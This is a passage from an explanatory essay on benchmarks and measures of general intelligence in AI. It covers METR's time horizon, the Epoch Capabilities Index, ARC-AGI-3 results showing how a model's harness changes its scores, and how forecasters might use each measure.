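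Causal path entropy has no widely known equivalent test. Song and colleagues came close by scoring language models on the variety of states they visited, as well as on empowerment. In τ-bench, variety had a rank correlation of −0.71 with reward, compared with 0.71 for empowerment, because better models tried fewer different commands. Neither figure is conclusive, since the test covered only three models in two task areas. Causal path entropy would also count the futures an agent could reach, not just those it did reach. Even so, the result supports the earlier objection that variety alone does not distinguish skill from noise.

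### Tasks that people choose

Forecasters mostly follow measures that resemble the Legg-Hutter definition but don't use its formula. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and how often an AI system succeeds at them. The system's *time horizon* is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. If a system completes 90% of 10-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few eight-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks.

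Both measures score success across a range of tasks, as Υ does, but people choose the tasks. Their choice determines how much each ability counts, as the weights do in Υ. Legg and Veness consider a complex reference machine that would resemble the real world, so that each challenge came up about as often as it does in life. A well-chosen collection of tasks is meant to achieve something similar. It leaves out environments that nobody cares about, but it may also leave out abilities the designers did not think to test.

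### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests players in worlds that people have chosen but that are unfamiliar to the player, as Υ requires. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced this series of turn-based games in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the skill into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

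The first models tested on ARC-AGI-3 did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on a set of unpublished games.

Some of the difficulty came from the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the company's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. According to the website Noqta, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the change. Noqta explains that the original harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed about 175,000 characters. The oldest part contains the model's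 first discoveries about the game's rules, which it has to work out for itself.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
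|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning raised Astra's score by 24 points with the Standard harness and almost halved the cost, because Astra needed fewer actions. The amount of reasoning made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra's best score without the adapter was 36 points lower than its medium-effort score with it. No later result appears to have changed these findings by early October 2026.

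Both sets of scores can be correct, because changing a model's memory system changes its policy, which makes it a different agent in Legg and Hutter's terms. A forecaster might use the higher score to judge what a company can deploy, but comparing models from different companies requires a harness that works the same way for all of them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter.

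ARC-AGI-3 also shows why percentages can mislead about the speed of progress. If ability improved steadily between GPT-5.5's 0.43% and Astra's 62.7%, and the score followed the S-shaped curve that test designers often use, five equal steps in ability would give scores of about 1.4%, 4.5%, 13%, 34% and 63%. Progress would look almost flat at first and then very sudden. On the same curve, switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort has about the same effect as three of those steps. The curve is an assumption, and the harness may have changed between the two models' tests, so the steps do not measure real progress.

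ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in these games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might one day look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. According to Live Science, the benchmark's organisers reply that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

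Their definition supports this reply. A system that cannot solve a game people can solve lacks a skill that people have, but solving every game in one collection does not show that it could learn every other skill. The result is still evidence against the claim that language models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state, which is close to what Hutter means by learning a compact model.

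### Which measures help a forecaster?

To forecast general intelligence from a measure, somebody needs a score for current systems, a trend, and a level that would count as success.

| Measure | Score for current systems | Trend | Level that would count as general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression of text | Yes | Yes | None agreed |
| AIQ | Published scores are for small learning agents | No | None, and the highest achievable score is unknown |
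| Empowerment of language-model agents | For models up to o3, in a few environments | No | None |
| Causal path entropy | No established test | No | None |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, within the range of its tasks | Yes | None built in |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Yes | None built in |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Short, and near its ceiling with one harness | Human performance, which ARC Prize does not treat as sufficient |

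Of these measures, compression has the longest record of results on real AI systems. But Hutter Prize entries are too small to show how large pretrained models are progressing, and log loss stops tracking benchmark scores after post-training. Predicting text about as well as people do is not a sign of general intelligence, since the latest prize-winning program already compresses text to within the range Shannon estimated for English from human predictions.

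AIQ has the clearest link to a definition of general intelligence and could in principle score any agent that can choose numbered actions. But running a large language model for 100,000 cycles in thousands of random worlds would be extremely expensive. Shorter trials would favour agents that learn fast, so researchers would have to report the trial length with every score. They would also have to show that success in random BF programs correlates with success at tasks people care about. Song and colleagues did test whether empowerment correlates with task success, and found that it did in some cases but not in others.

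Efficiency is another reason to prefer tests that report more than one number. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses, while ARC Prize treats efficiency as part of intelligence and plots each model's score against its cost per task on its *Leaderboard*. The score alone is enough to forecast when a machine could first do a job, but forecasting when companies would use it widely also requires knowing the cost.

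The time horizon is the easiest of these measures to turn into a date because it uses a unit people understand and has no fixed maximum, although the longest tasks in the test limit what METR can measure. The forecaster still has to choose a target. A working year (about 2,000 hours) is 12 times as long as a working month (about 167 hours), a difference of 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubled every six months, two forecasters who agreed on all the data but chose these two targets would give dates about 21 months apart. They could also disagree about whether succeeding half the time is enough and whether success at the measured tasks would carry over to the rest of human work.
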